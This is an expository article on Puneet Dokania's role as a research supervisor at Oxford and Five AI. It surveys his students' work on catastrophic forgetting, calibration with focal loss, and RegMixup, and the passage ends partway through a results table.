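# Puneet Dokania as a research supervisor at Oxford and Five AI

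## Dokania's two posts, his students, and the tie between Oxford and Five AI

Puneet Dokania is a machine learning and computer vision researcher who holds two posts in Britain. He is a senior researcher in the Torr Vision Group at the University of Oxford, where he works mainly with doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. At Bosch, the German engineering company, he leads teams in several countries that build foundation models for driving. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. He works from the Oxford office of Five AI, a driverless-car software company that Bosch bought in 2022, and says on his web page that he also helps shape Five AI's research agenda.

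Dokania took his doctorate in France between October 2012 and March 2016, at the computing institute INRIA and the engineering school CentraleSupélec, under M. Pawan Kumar and Nikos Paragios. Kumar had been a doctoral student of Philip Torr, the professor who runs the Oxford group, so Dokania already had a connection to the group when he arrived. He had also worked on a driving problem about three years before Five AI existed, in his 2012 master's thesis on predicting when a driver is about to change lanes.

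Much of the research by the people Dokania has guided concerns reliability, meaning whether a model keeps what it learned, indicates when it may be wrong, and holds up on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. In *Calibration of Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a conference tutorial in Paris, Dokania (2023) gave the example of a network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. Such a network is usually accurate, but it can be very confident about a picture it gets wrong, or about one that shows neither animal. It also often makes mistakes when pictures look different from the ones it was trained on. This difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. A driving system trained on dry roads, for example, might encounter it in the first snow of the winter.

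Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. For example, a company might fine-tune a general image model on road signs. This takes far less computation than training from scratch, but the model may lose older abilities, and several of Dokania's students worked on this problem.

According to his University of Oxford biography, Torr took his doctorate at Oxford, spent six years at Microsoft Research and then became a professor at Oxford Brookes University. He formed his group at Brookes in 2005 and brought it to Oxford when he returned in 2013. The Torr Vision Group began in computer vision but now lists its subjects as AI safety and AI for science, so a student's turn towards safety may not have come from Five AI.

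Five AI started in 2015 or 2016. Bosch gave 2016 when it announced the purchase, but Five AI celebrated its fifth birthday in 2020, which implies 2015. The company ran trials of autonomous vehicles on public roads, then moved towards selling tools. By the time of the sale, its main product was a cloud platform on which engineers develop and test self-driving software using recorded data and simulation. It had about 140 staff at six British sites, with its headquarters in Cambridge.

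### Who supervised whom

A student on Oxford's doctorate, the DPhil, usually works for three or four years under one or more supervisors, who discuss the research, read drafts and report to the university on progress. Two examiners then read the thesis and question the student. In machine learning, the thesis is often a set of published papers rewritten as chapters. Supervisors tend to be co-authors of those papers alongside other collaborators, so you can't tell from joint papers alone who supervised whom.

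On his page, Dokania marks some students "officially", which he says means that he formally co-supervises them at Oxford, with Torr and others, and writes regular reviews and reports for them. The table follows his list and adds later posts from other sources where he gives none. The last row covers Samyak Jain, who is not on the list.

| Person | Years with Dokania | Status | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
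| Arslan Chaudhry | Jan 2017–Nov 2020 | Formal co-supervision | DeepMind |
| Viveka Kulharia | 2017–2021 | Formal co-supervision | Not given |
| Jishnu Mukhoti | Intern 2018–19, doctorate 2019–2024 | Formal co-supervision | Finster AI (founding team) |
| Pau de Jorge | Oct 2020–May 2024 | Formal co-supervision | Naver Labs |
| Chen Lin | From Oct 2020 | Formal co-supervision | Not given |
| Daniela Massiceti | Oct 2016–Dec 2018 | Doctoral student, no official mark | Microsoft Research Cambridge |
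| Arnab Ghosh | Jan 2017–mid-2019 | Intern, then doctoral student, no official mark | Not given |
| Amartya Sanyal | 2018–2021 | Doctoral student, no official mark | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems |
| Francesco Pinto | 2020–July 2023 | Doctoral student, no official mark | University of Chicago, Google DeepMind |
| Ameya Prabhu | Sept 2020–2024 | Doctoral student, no official mark | Not given |
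| Alexandru Buburuzan | From 2025 | Doctoral student, no official mark | Current student |
| Anuj Sharma | Feb–Aug 2017 | Master's thesis intern, marked official | Five AI |
| Samyak Jain | Oct 2023–June 2024 | Intern at Five AI | Microsoft Research India |

Dokania's marks agree well with other documents where a check is possible. The clearest confirmation comes from the Oxford Research Archive, the university's thesis collection, which lists Torr and Dokania as the two supervisors of Kulharia's thesis, *Towards diverse generation and reliable classification using neural networks* (2022). In *Continual Learning for Efficient Machine Learning* (2020), Chaudhry thanks Torr as supervisor and then Dokania, "who acted as my secondary supervisor" and patiently taught him how to do research. Mukhoti's CV lists three supervisors: Torr, Dokania and Yarin Gal, who runs another Oxford machine-learning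 group. The archive lists two supervisors for de Jorge's thesis, *Towards efficient and reliable neural networks*, which is consistent with Dokania and Torr supervising it together.

Descriptions of Dokania's role in Pinto's supervision differ slightly, but all are consistent with the missing mark. In his CV of February 2022, Pinto (2022) listed Torr, Atılım Güneş Baydin and Victor Prisacariu as supervisors and put Dokania under "other collaborations", though he also gave Dokania as a referee. A later biography, the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Francesco Pinto*, lists the same three advisers and adds that Dokania advised him informally.

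The mark shows that Dokania had a duty to report to the university on the progress of five doctoral students. He therefore plausibly had a say in the direction of their theses, but the mark doesn't show who thought of any particular idea in them. It also doesn't measure how closely he worked with a student. Dokania lists four papers with Prabhu among his main publications and only two with Mukhoti, yet Mukhoti has the mark and Prabhu does not. The first of the Prabhu papers came out in August 2020, just before Prabhu started the doctorate.

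The Torr Vision Group lists Chaudhry, Prabhu, Pinto, Mukhoti and de Jorge among its 56 graduated doctoral students, but not Jain. Jain's CV lists his internship at "Five AI and Torr Vision Group", with Dokania as mentor, while his website mentions only Five AI Oxford. The internship led to *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), whose title page gives Five AI as Jain's only affiliation and both Five AI and Oxford as Dokania's. Jain was probably a company intern with easy access to the university group.

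Jain was interested in the subject of that paper before he joined Five AI. From May to October 2023 he was at David Krueger's AI safety lab in Cambridge, studying what fine-tuning changes inside a model. In November, a month into his internship, he gave a talk on fine-tuning at both the Cambridge lab and Five AI. The company, or Dokania, chose to take him on and let him continue with the subject.

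### The documents on the tie

Torr's link to the company is older. The university describes him as Five AI's chief scientific adviser, and DeepAI's *Philip Torr*, an unofficial profile page, gives 2016 as his starting date. He also holds a chair that bears the company's name. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Philip Torr FREng* lists it as the Five AI/RAEng Research Chair in Computer Vision. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Philip Torr* still uses the title after the company's sale to Bosch, in a longer form that adds machine learning.

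A joint title of this kind suggests that the company sponsors the post. The amount and terms of Five AI's funding would be more informative, but none of these biographies gives them. The group also had other industry partners. The University of Oxford's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning* page lists Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Sony, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent before Five AI among the group's collaborators. Torr's two roles are good evidence that the leader of the group had a standing interest in the company's success, but they are very little evidence of what any one student worked on.

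Five AI does not appear as the funder of Chaudhry's, Kulharia's or Mukhoti's doctorate. The Rhodes Trust paid for Chaudhry's first three years and Amazon for the last. Kulharia had funding from the Toyota Research Institute, and Mukhoti had an Oxford studentship. Five AI could still have offered the students other things, such as an internship, colleagues or a problem to work on, and it offered Mukhoti all three.

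The date of Dokania's own move is uncertain. His profile on The Org, a website that collects career histories, lists him at Oxford from 2016 to 2020 and at Five AI as a principal research scientist from 2020. The profile is a shaky source, since it also lists him as still studying for the doctorate he finished in 2016. Pinto's CV confirms that Dokania held both posts by February 2022. Mukhoti's CV is evidence against a simple switch in 2020, because it lists Dokania and Stuart Golodetz as joint hosts of Mukhoti's internship at Five AI from August 2018 to August 2019. The internship was on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Either Dokania already had some role in the company at the time or he helped to host Mukhoti from the university side.

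Five AI's list of papers from 2018 to 2024 also helps to date the move roughly. Dokania's page shows five main publications from 2018 and 2019, and the company lists one of them, a paper on forgetting with Chaudhry and Torr. The page shows 24 from 2020 to 2024, of which the company lists 18. The increase fits a move in 2020 or shortly before. On balance, 2020 looks right for the formal appointment, with some involvement earlier.

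Five AI's list of papers may overstate how much Oxford research was done at the company. Torr is a co-author of five of the seven papers listed for 2018, but a company can list a paper because one author advises it or works for it part of the week, and there are signs that this happened. Five AI lists the 2024 paper on forgetting in foundation models by Mukhoti, Gal, Torr and Dokania. In his CV, Mukhoti credits that project to the Torr Vision Group and Gal's group, without mentioning the company. He credits both Five AI and the Torr Vision Group for the earlier calibration paper, which began during his internship. His account deserves more weight than the list because he knew where he had done the work.

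The papers that the company left out include two of Prabhu's on continual learning (training a model on tasks or data that arrive one after another) and de Jorge's 2024 paper on inserting unfamiliar objects into images to test whether a vision system notices them. De Jorge's thesis, which includes this work, opens with the demands of autonomous agents and gives self-driving as its example of an application where reliability matters. If the company had chosen papers for their relevance to driving, it would surely have listed the 2024 paper. The list is therefore better evidence of who was attached to Five AI, and when, than of what research the company wanted.

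People moved between Oxford and Five AI in both directions. Sharma went to Five AI after a master's internship with Dokania in 2017. Tom Joy took his doctorate in Torr's group and then joined the company, where he became a co-author of Jain's paper. Nick Lord, another former member of the group, appears on the company's side in the team photographs of Dokania's 2023 talk. In the other direction, Francisco Eiras was a research engineer at Five AI before he started an Oxford doctorate with Torr as one of his advisers, according to a speaker biography for OWASP, a software-security organisation. Mukhoti went from intern to doctoral student within two months, and Pinto did a Five AI internship during his doctorate, comparing how well two kinds of network estimate their own uncertainty in driving applications. With this much movement, ideas could easily have spread without anyone at the company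 giving instructions. Influence is also hard to trace because the same few people worked in both places.

Five AI says on its website that autonomous transport poses hard problems in vision, learning and robotics, and that it built up its collaborations with academic groups to solve them. It does not name a project in that statement.

Bosch began paying Dokania after it bought Five AI, and his work later changed. He now describes his job there as the global lead for vision-language-action models, which take in images and language and output actions, such as driving manoeuvres. Five AI still works on testing. In 2026 Zenzic, the body that promotes self-driving technology in Britain, announced government funding for a new Five AI simulator that turns real camera images into photorealistic scenes and then varies the light and weather. In 2023 and 2024, after the purchase, Jain studied why a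 chatbot refuses a harmful request, which neither Dokania's current job nor Five AI's testing work requires.

The main record of Dokania's own views is the Paris tutorial of 3 October 2023. There he suggested that networks may be unreliable because researchers design them for accuracy on fairly small datasets under controlled conditions, and not for robustness. He argued for considering all the failure modes together, since a remedy for one can affect another. He expected that large language models would most likely stay out of safety-critical uses without "proper penetration testing and reliability certificates", and he saw a good research opportunity there. He also asked whether one could keep fine-tuning a model with guarantees that it stays reliable.

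This is the closest Dokania comes to stating a position on AI safety, and it is an engineer's view of whether a system is fit to be deployed. He did not discuss supervision. The timing is still suggestive, because Jain started at Five AI that same month. Dokania had said publicly that he was interested in the reliability of language models, so Bosch need not have asked for the project.

By 2025, targetjobs carried a Five AI advert for research internships of six to nine months, ideally ending in a paper at a leading conference. Interns would have some freedom over their project, provided that it fitted the company's main focus on technology for driverless cars. The examples were new approaches to driving with vision and language models, simulators for training and testing, and the robustness of driving models under distribution shift. Another copy of the advert, on Hunt UK Visa Sponsors,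 places the company within the Automated Driving Alliance, a partnership that includes Bosch. In the 2026 advert, Five AI's *Research Intern*, the company instead describes itself as a global team that builds driving technology on foundation models, which closely matches Dokania's present job.

Job boards trim and rewrite these texts before publishing them, so small changes of wording from one year to the next are weak evidence. The 2025 condition is explicit enough to matter, but it applies to interns, and doctoral students answer to the university. It also came too late to apply to Jain, who had left in June 2024 and whose project would not have fitted it easily. It would hardly have constrained someone working on distribution shift, since Torr's students had been publishing on that subject for years.

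## Doctoral research on how models forget

A neural network keeps everything it has learned in one set of weights. Training on a new task changes those weights, and accuracy on older tasks often collapses, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Chaudhry, Prabhu and Mukhoti all worked on it with Dokania, first in small networks trained from scratch and later in large pretrained ones. Nearly all their experiments were on image classification, and their models are small by 2026 standards. The scores below are therefore out of date, though the measures and arguments have aged better.

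### Measuring forgetting

In 2018 new methods tended to come with their own tests, which made them hard to compare. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed two common measures. Write $a_{k,j}$ for a network's accuracy on test images from task $j$ after it has trained on tasks 1 to $k$ in order. Its forgetting of task $j$ is the best accuracy it ever had on that task minus the accuracy it has now:

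$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}$$

In the paper's example, a network learns four tasks. Its accuracy on the first is 0.7 after one task, 0.8 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.5 after all four. Forgetting is therefore 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older measure started from the accuracy right after the first task and would give 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which leaves out the improvement from learning the second task. Averaging forgetting over all earlier tasks gives a single score for the network.

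The second measure, intransigence, measures how far a network fails to learn a new task. It is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference network trained on the data from all tasks up to $k$ together, minus the accuracy of the network that learned the tasks in order. If the reference network scored 0.9 on the fourth task and the network trained in order scored 0.75, intransigence would be 0.15.

You need both the forgetting and intransigence scores, because a network whose weights never change won't forget anything but can't learn either. In the experiments, an established method called elastic weight consolidation came close to this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a forgetting score of only 0.08 but an intransigence of 0.77.

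The paper's own method, RWalk, reduces forgetting by making important weights costly to change. While training on a new task, it minimises

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i (F_i + s_i)(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary error on the new task, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the previous task, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The Fisher information, $F_i$, is high when a small change in the weight would greatly alter the network's output probabilities. The score $s_i$ is high when changing the weight in earlier training reduced the error a lot but changed the outputs little. The penalty keeps weights with high scores close to their old values, so the network learns the new task mainly by changing weights with low scores.

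How well this worked depended heavily on the test. The network learned the ten digits in five pairs. In the easier version, it received the pair's number at test time, so for a picture from the last pair it only had to choose between 8 and 9. RWalk and two other methods all scored 99.3%, and plain training scored 90.3%. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, plain training fell to 38.0% and elastic weight consolidation scored 55.8%.

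Storing ten old images per class raised one competing method from 57.6% to 78.7%, and RWalk reached 82.5% with the same ten. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, RWalk scored 34.0% with stored images and both competing methods scored 33.6%, so RWalk's refined importance scores added almost nothing there.

All four researchers gave Oxford as their only affiliation. They thanked the Rhodes Trust and public research funders, and no company.

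*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) tests experience replay, which trains a network on stored images along with new ones. For every ten images of the current task, the procedure adds ten drawn at random from a small memory and trains on all twenty together. The network sees each new image once. On a version of CIFAR-100 split into tasks, replay with a memory of one image per class gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, compared with 40.6% for plain training and 54.9% for A-GEM, a more elaborate memory method that Chaudhry had also developed. With 13 images per class, the best form of replay scored 68.5%, about the same as a network trained on all the tasks together.

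Earlier researchers had dismissed the idea because they were sure a network would memorise so few images. It did memorise them, but this did little harm. In a test with rotated digits, training on ten stored images alone cut accuracy on the first task from 85% to 40%. Adding the second task's data usually prevented the damage, because the network could no longer fit only the ten images. Accuracy still fell to 30% when the two tasks nearly contradicted each other, since an upside-down 2 might look like a 5.

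These experiments used the easier kind of test that the 2018 paper had warned about, in which the network is told which task each image belongs to. In a later, harder test on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes arrived one at a time without task labels, replay still beat A-GEM, scoring 40.6% to A-GEM's 10.2%. By 2026 replay had become the most popular defence against forgetting, according to *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026).

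Chaudhry, Dokania and Torr wrote the 2019 paper at Oxford, with two co-authors at Facebook AI Research and others at universities in Saudi Arabia and Australia. Any company involvement in this line of work came from Facebook, whose research group also hosts the code.

### Two sceptical baselines

If a handful of stored images helps so much, the rest of a method may add very little. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania tested this in *GDumb* (2020) with a deliberately simple method. The name stands for "greedy sampler and dumb learner". The sampler has a fixed number of slots and fills them as images arrive. Once they are full, it makes room for an under-represented class by deleting a random image from the largest one. With 500 slots and ten classes, it ends up with about 50 images of each. When a prediction is needed, the learner trains a new network from scratch on the stored images alone.

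The team ran GDumb in ten settings that other researchers had designed for their own methods. The table gives final accuracy in six cases, including two where another method did better than GDumb.

| Test | Stored images | GDumb | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single pass | 500 | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, single pass | 500 | 45.8% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-10, single pass | 1,000 | 61.3% | 49.3% |
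| CIFAR-10, blurred task boundaries | 500 | 45.8% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-100, repeated passes over each task | 2,000 | 24.1% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-100, single pass, task known | 1,105 | 60.3% | 68.5% |

GDumb works as a control. A method that loses to it has gained less from the whole stream than a new network gains from a few hundred saved images. On a benchmark where methods lose to GDumb, a high score is poor evidence that a method retains what it learned.

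In the last row, GDumb lost to Chaudhry's replay from tiny memories, so there the network did gain something from the stream beyond the stored images. In the row above, GDumb lost by almost 23 points to a method called BiC. Yet when the tester began with 50 classes of the same photographs and added the rest one at a time, GDumb beat BiC by 58.4% to 47.1% on average accuracy. Because the ranking reversed when the same data was divided differently, these results are weak evidence of which method is better in general. Some of GDumb's lead on photographs may also come from its training recipe, which blends pairs of images, though it won on MNIST without blending.

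Prabhu and colleagues also criticised the measures of forgetting and intransigence, which Dokania and Torr had helped devise two years earlier. Both measures require tasks to arrive in separate blocks and fail when classes mix over time.

One objection to GDumb is that it may not be a continual learner. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) points out that nothing carries over from one task to the next, which reduces the problem to choosing samples. That is true, but it doesn't justify the methods that GDumb beat. *FETCH* (2024) raises a more practical objection, that licences, privacy and storage space can all rule out keeping raw images.

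GDumb is the first of these papers to list Dokania under both Oxford and Five AI. Prabhu and Torr are listed under Oxford alone. The acknowledgements name Five AI along with a research council, the Royal Academy of Engineering and Facebook. Five AI also includes the paper on its *Research Publications* page.

Four years later, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, turned the same scepticism on the features that a network learns. Features are the numbers a network computes from an image before it decides on a class. The team replaced them with a fixed random formula and called the method RanDumb. It works as follows:

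1. Before any data arrive, draw random vectors $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_D$ and never change them.
2. Turn each image $x$ into a long list of values $\cos(\omega_i^\top x)$ and $\sin(\omega_i^\top x)$. Images with similar pixels get similar lists.
3. Keep a running average of the lists for each class, and a running estimate of how the values vary together.
4. Give a new image the class whose average is nearest, after rescaling so that no group of related values dominates the distance.

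RanDumb stores no images and processes each one only once. It also has almost nothing to forget, because an average doesn't depend on the order in which the data arrive.

The benchmark closest to RanDumb's own conditions presents classes one at a time and allows methods to store nothing. RanDumb scored 98.3% on MNIST against 92.3% for the best rival, 28.6% against 26.5% on CIFAR-100, and 17.7% against 14.9% on miniImageNet, a somewhat harder set of photographs. It lost on CIFAR-10, 55.6% to 58.9%. On all four datasets, it scored 5.6 to 14.3 points higher than a rival that did learn its features as the data came in.

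The main reply to such results is that the benchmarks are at fault, not continual learning itself. Prabhu and colleagues make a large part of this argument themselves. A network trained on all the CIFAR-100 classes together, but for only one pass, reached 33.0%, compared with RanDumb's 28.6%, so even a perfect cure for forgetting could have added only about four points. They conclude that the tests are too restrictive for studying how networks learn features, and they favour benchmarks that limit computing time instead of memory.

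The reply is convincing for CIFAR-100 but less so for CIFAR-10, where the same joint training reached 74.2%. Much higher accuracy than RanDumb's 55.6% was therefore possible, but methods that stored nothing mostly failed to achieve it. Learned features did better than RanDumb when more data was available. With 1,000 stored images, GDumb scored 61.2% on CIFAR-10 in the same paper. The finding therefore concerns learning from a single pass with little or no memory. The team offered no theory of why learned features do so badly in that setting, and advised against using RanDumb in real products.

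This paper lists Oxford as Dokania's only affiliation, though he and Torr thank Five AI for its support. Meta funded Prabhu, and other co-authors were at Apple and IIIT Hyderabad, an Indian technology institute.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Randomized Representations in Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025) later extended the use of random features from images to graphs, such as networks of linked records, where general pretrained models are hard to find. For images, there is now a stronger choice than pure randomness. *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (2026) compares ways of adding a random layer on top of a pretrained network. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renderings of objects, choosing the random layer with some guidance from the data reached a final accuracy of 86.4% when ten classes arrived at a time.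 RanPAC, which chooses the layer purely at random, reached 84.6%.

### Forgetting in pretrained models

Prabhu's team also tried a frozen pretrained network in place of the random formula, and training only a simple classifier on top beat most methods that kept adjusting the network. This suggests leaving a foundation model unchanged, but a frozen model can do badly on specialised material such as satellite pictures, where fine-tuning the whole model gives clearly better results. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) examines the harm that such fine-tuning can do.

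They mainly studied CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. Nobody can list everything such a model can recognise, so they needed an indirect measure. They took a dataset not used in fine-tuning, froze the model's image encoder, and trained a single linear layer to classify the images from the encoder's features. The accuracy of this "linear probe" shows how well the features still separate the classes. They subtracted the accuracy before fine-tuning from the accuracy after it, so a negative result means the model has lost concepts. When they fine-tuned on several tasks in a row, they subtracted the best earlier accuracy instead, following the 2018 measure of forgetting.

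All six existing ways of fine-tuning caused some loss. The mildest penalised changes to the weights, much as RWalk does but with every weight counted equally. Mukhoti and colleagues argued that this was the wrong thing to hold still, because two quite different sets of weights can produce nearly the same outputs. Their method, LDIFS, penalises changes in the features:

$$L_{\text{LDIFS}} = L + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert \Phi_{\text{new}}(x_n) - \Phi_{\text{old}}(x_n) \rVert^2$$

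$\Phi_{\text{old}}(x_n)$ contains the original model's features for training image $x_n$, taken from several layers, and $\Phi_{\text{new}}(x_n)$ contains the features of the model being fine-tuned. Using only the last layer worked much worse. The penalty needs only the fine-tuning images, but it also kept features steady on other datasets.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the fine-tuning task, then the average change in percentage points on other datasets. All three methods start from the same kind of classifier, so they differ only in the penalty.

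| Fine-tuning task | No penalty | Penalty on weights | Penalty on features (LDIFS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.5%, −8.73 | 96.5%, −2.11 | 97.0%, −0.29 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.7%, −6.02 | 99.2%, +1.49 | 99.5%, +2.64 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 98.9%, −3.75 | 98.2%, −0.85 | 98.2%, +1.32 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98.5%, −0.94 | 95.0%, +1.18 | 97.8%, +1.27 |
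| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 85.0%, −0.63 | 83.9%, +0.47 | 85.3%, −0.18 |
| General photographs (ImageNet) | 82.1%, −0.87 | 80.8%, −0.10 | 82.2%, +0.35 |

LDIFS had the best score on other datasets for eight of the ten fine-tuning tasks. The weight penalty already prevents much of the forgetting, but it can limit how well the model learns the new task, as it did with the traffic signs. This is again Chaudhry's trade-off between forgetting and intransigence, and the clearest advantage of LDIFS is that it causes less intransigence.

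The advantage held when models learned tasks in sequence. After training on house numbers, then CIFAR-10, then aerial scenes, a model with LDIFS still scored 96.7% on the house numbers, compared with 93.3% for the best of five older continual-learning methods. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones of the same family, even without the penalty.

A linear probe can only detect losses on the datasets that someone thinks to test. The team admitted that nobody has a firm definition of a "concept", and warned that penalising a model for moving away from its old version will preserve its biases and unwanted behaviours along with its knowledge. That would be a serious drawback when fine-tuning is meant to remove a behaviour.

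Mukhoti, Gal and Torr listed only Oxford as their affiliation, while Dokania listed both Oxford and Five AI. Public grants supported the work, and the team thanked the Royal Academy of Engineering and Five AI. Of the ten datasets, only the one of traffic signs has much to do with driving.

Later researchers have refined the idea of preserving features. LDIFS keeps each image's features near their old position, whereas *Proxy-FDA* (2025) preserves the relative positions of neighbouring images' features. It reports state-of-the-art results in reducing forgetting and extends the tests to captioning images and answering questions about them.

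Researchers have disagreed about how much forgetting occurs in the features themselves. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* describes an earlier finding that there is very little, even with no protection, which led several groups to work on the final classifier instead. A more recent study compared linear probes before and after training, as Mukhoti had done, and found that forgetting does occur in the features. Mukhoti's results suggest the same, at least for fine-tuning without a penalty.

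Mukhoti and colleagues left language models mostly to others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) has since taken up forgetting there.

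## Doctoral research on confidence and robustness

A neural network that retains what it learned earlier can still give wrong answers with high confidence, or fail when someone slightly alters an image. Mukhoti, Kulharia, Pinto, de Jorge and Sanyal worked on these problems with Dokania in five papers that first appeared between 2020 and 2022. They mostly used image classifiers and public datasets, and none of the papers tested a driving system.

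### Calibration and focal loss

A classifier gives each possible class a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. The classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a self-driving car in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. If the car's network has low confidence about whether there is an obstacle ahead, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. They also showed that calibration had got worse as networks improved. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old five-layer one, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

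The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ groups by confidence. For each group $B_m$, the formula compares the average confidence with the share of predictions that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It makes the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 right, which is 55%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

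Part of the trouble comes from cross-entropy, the usual training loss. For each image it equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This reaches zero only when $p$ is 1, so training keeps raising the network's confidence even after it classifies every training image correctly. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, tracked this in a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10. Late in training, the loss on test images began to rise, and the whole rise came from misclassified images, as the network became more confident in its wrong answers.

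Their remedy was focal loss, which other researchers had designed for detecting objects:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

The extra factor shrinks as $p$ grows. When $\gamma$ is 3 and $p$ is 0.9, the gradient on the last layer's weights is less than half a percent of what cross-entropy would give. When $\gamma$ is 5 and $p$ is 0.1, it is about a third larger. The network therefore still learns from images it gets wrong, but training does little to inflate its confidence in those it already gets right. Mukhoti and colleagues also proved that

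$$L_{\text{focal}} \geq \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p) - \gamma H[\hat p]$$

The KL term measures how far the predicted probabilities $\hat p$ are from the true labels $q$. The entropy $H$ is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes, so lowering this loss tends to favour less extreme predictions. A very high $\gamma$ stops learning too early. The team settled on $\gamma = 5$ when $p$ is below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ otherwise.

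The main competing method was temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, without changing which class scores highest. The table gives ECE in percent, before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.35 → 1.35 | 1.55 → 0.95 |
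| CIFAR-100 | 17.52 → 3.42 | 4.50 → 2.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs) | 15.32 → 5.48 | 1.76 → 1.76 |
| 20 Newsgroups (documents) | 17.92 → 2.39 | 6.92 → 2.19 |
| SST (sentences labelled by sentiment) | 7.37 → 2.62 | 9.19 → 1.83 |

The first three rows use the same 50-layer architecture. Accuracy barely changed on these image datasets, but on 20 Newsgroups the error rate rose from 26.7% to 28.0%. On SST, focal loss made calibration worse before temperature scaling. The best temperature there was 0.7, so focal loss had made the network underconfident.

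Much of focal loss's advantage disappears when networks trained with cross-entropy also get temperature scaling, falling from 13 points to 1.4 on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling doesn't require retraining, so the stronger argument for focal loss concerns unfamiliar inputs, where temperature scaling often fails. The team trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether they were less certain about pictures of house numbers. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a network is less certain about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Focal loss raised it from 61.7% to 90.8% in one network but only from 96.8% to 98.3% in another.

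ECE is also an average over one test set, so an engineer can't tell from a low score whether a car's confidence is right for, say, pedestrians at night.

The premise no longer fully holds for newer models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models are consistently underconfident on familiar data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem in CLIP, the model that Mukhoti later used to study forgetting. Focal loss would probably make such a model worse, as it did on SST. The doubts about temperature scaling have held up better. *Beyond Overconfidence* also found that corrections made after training help less as distribution shift grows and eventually do harm.

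Overconfidence persists in models that state how sure they are. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found it in most of the vision-language models it tested, though OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated. *CALIBER* (2026) improved the calibration of language models on unfamiliar question sets but still found it a hard problem. Standard calibration methods also assume one correct label per input, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out, so they don't suit a blurred picture that people would reasonably label in different ways.

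### RegMixup

Pinto started from a popular training method called Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels:

$$\bar x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \bar y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7, a picture of a cat blended with one of a dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". Training on blends usually improves accuracy, but a network trained only on them gets almost no unblended pictures with a single label. It learns to spread its probability over several classes for almost every picture. Its uncertainty is then a poor sign that a picture is unfamiliar, because it is high for familiar pictures too.

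Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, kept the ordinary loss on the clean image and added the loss on the blend:

$$L = \text{CE}(x_i, y_i) + \eta\,\text{CE}(\bar x, \bar y)$$

CE is cross-entropy, and setting $\eta$ to 1 worked well. In plain Mixup, the best setting usually draws $\lambda$ close to 0 or 1, so one image dominates, but with the clean images included, the best blends were close to half and half. These blends look like neither class, so they can stand in for unfamiliar inputs. The network learns to make confident predictions on clean images and uncertain ones on the blends.

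The table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The corrupted images have artificial damage such as noise and blur, while CIFAR-10.2 contains new photographs of the same classes. The last column gives AUROC for recognising house numbers as unfamiliar.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Corrupted images | CIFAR-10.2 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.14% | 76.60% | 84.79% | 96.00% |
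| Mixup | 97.01% | 81.68% | 86.55% | 87.53% |
| RegMixup | 97.46% | 83.13% | 88.05% | 96.72% |
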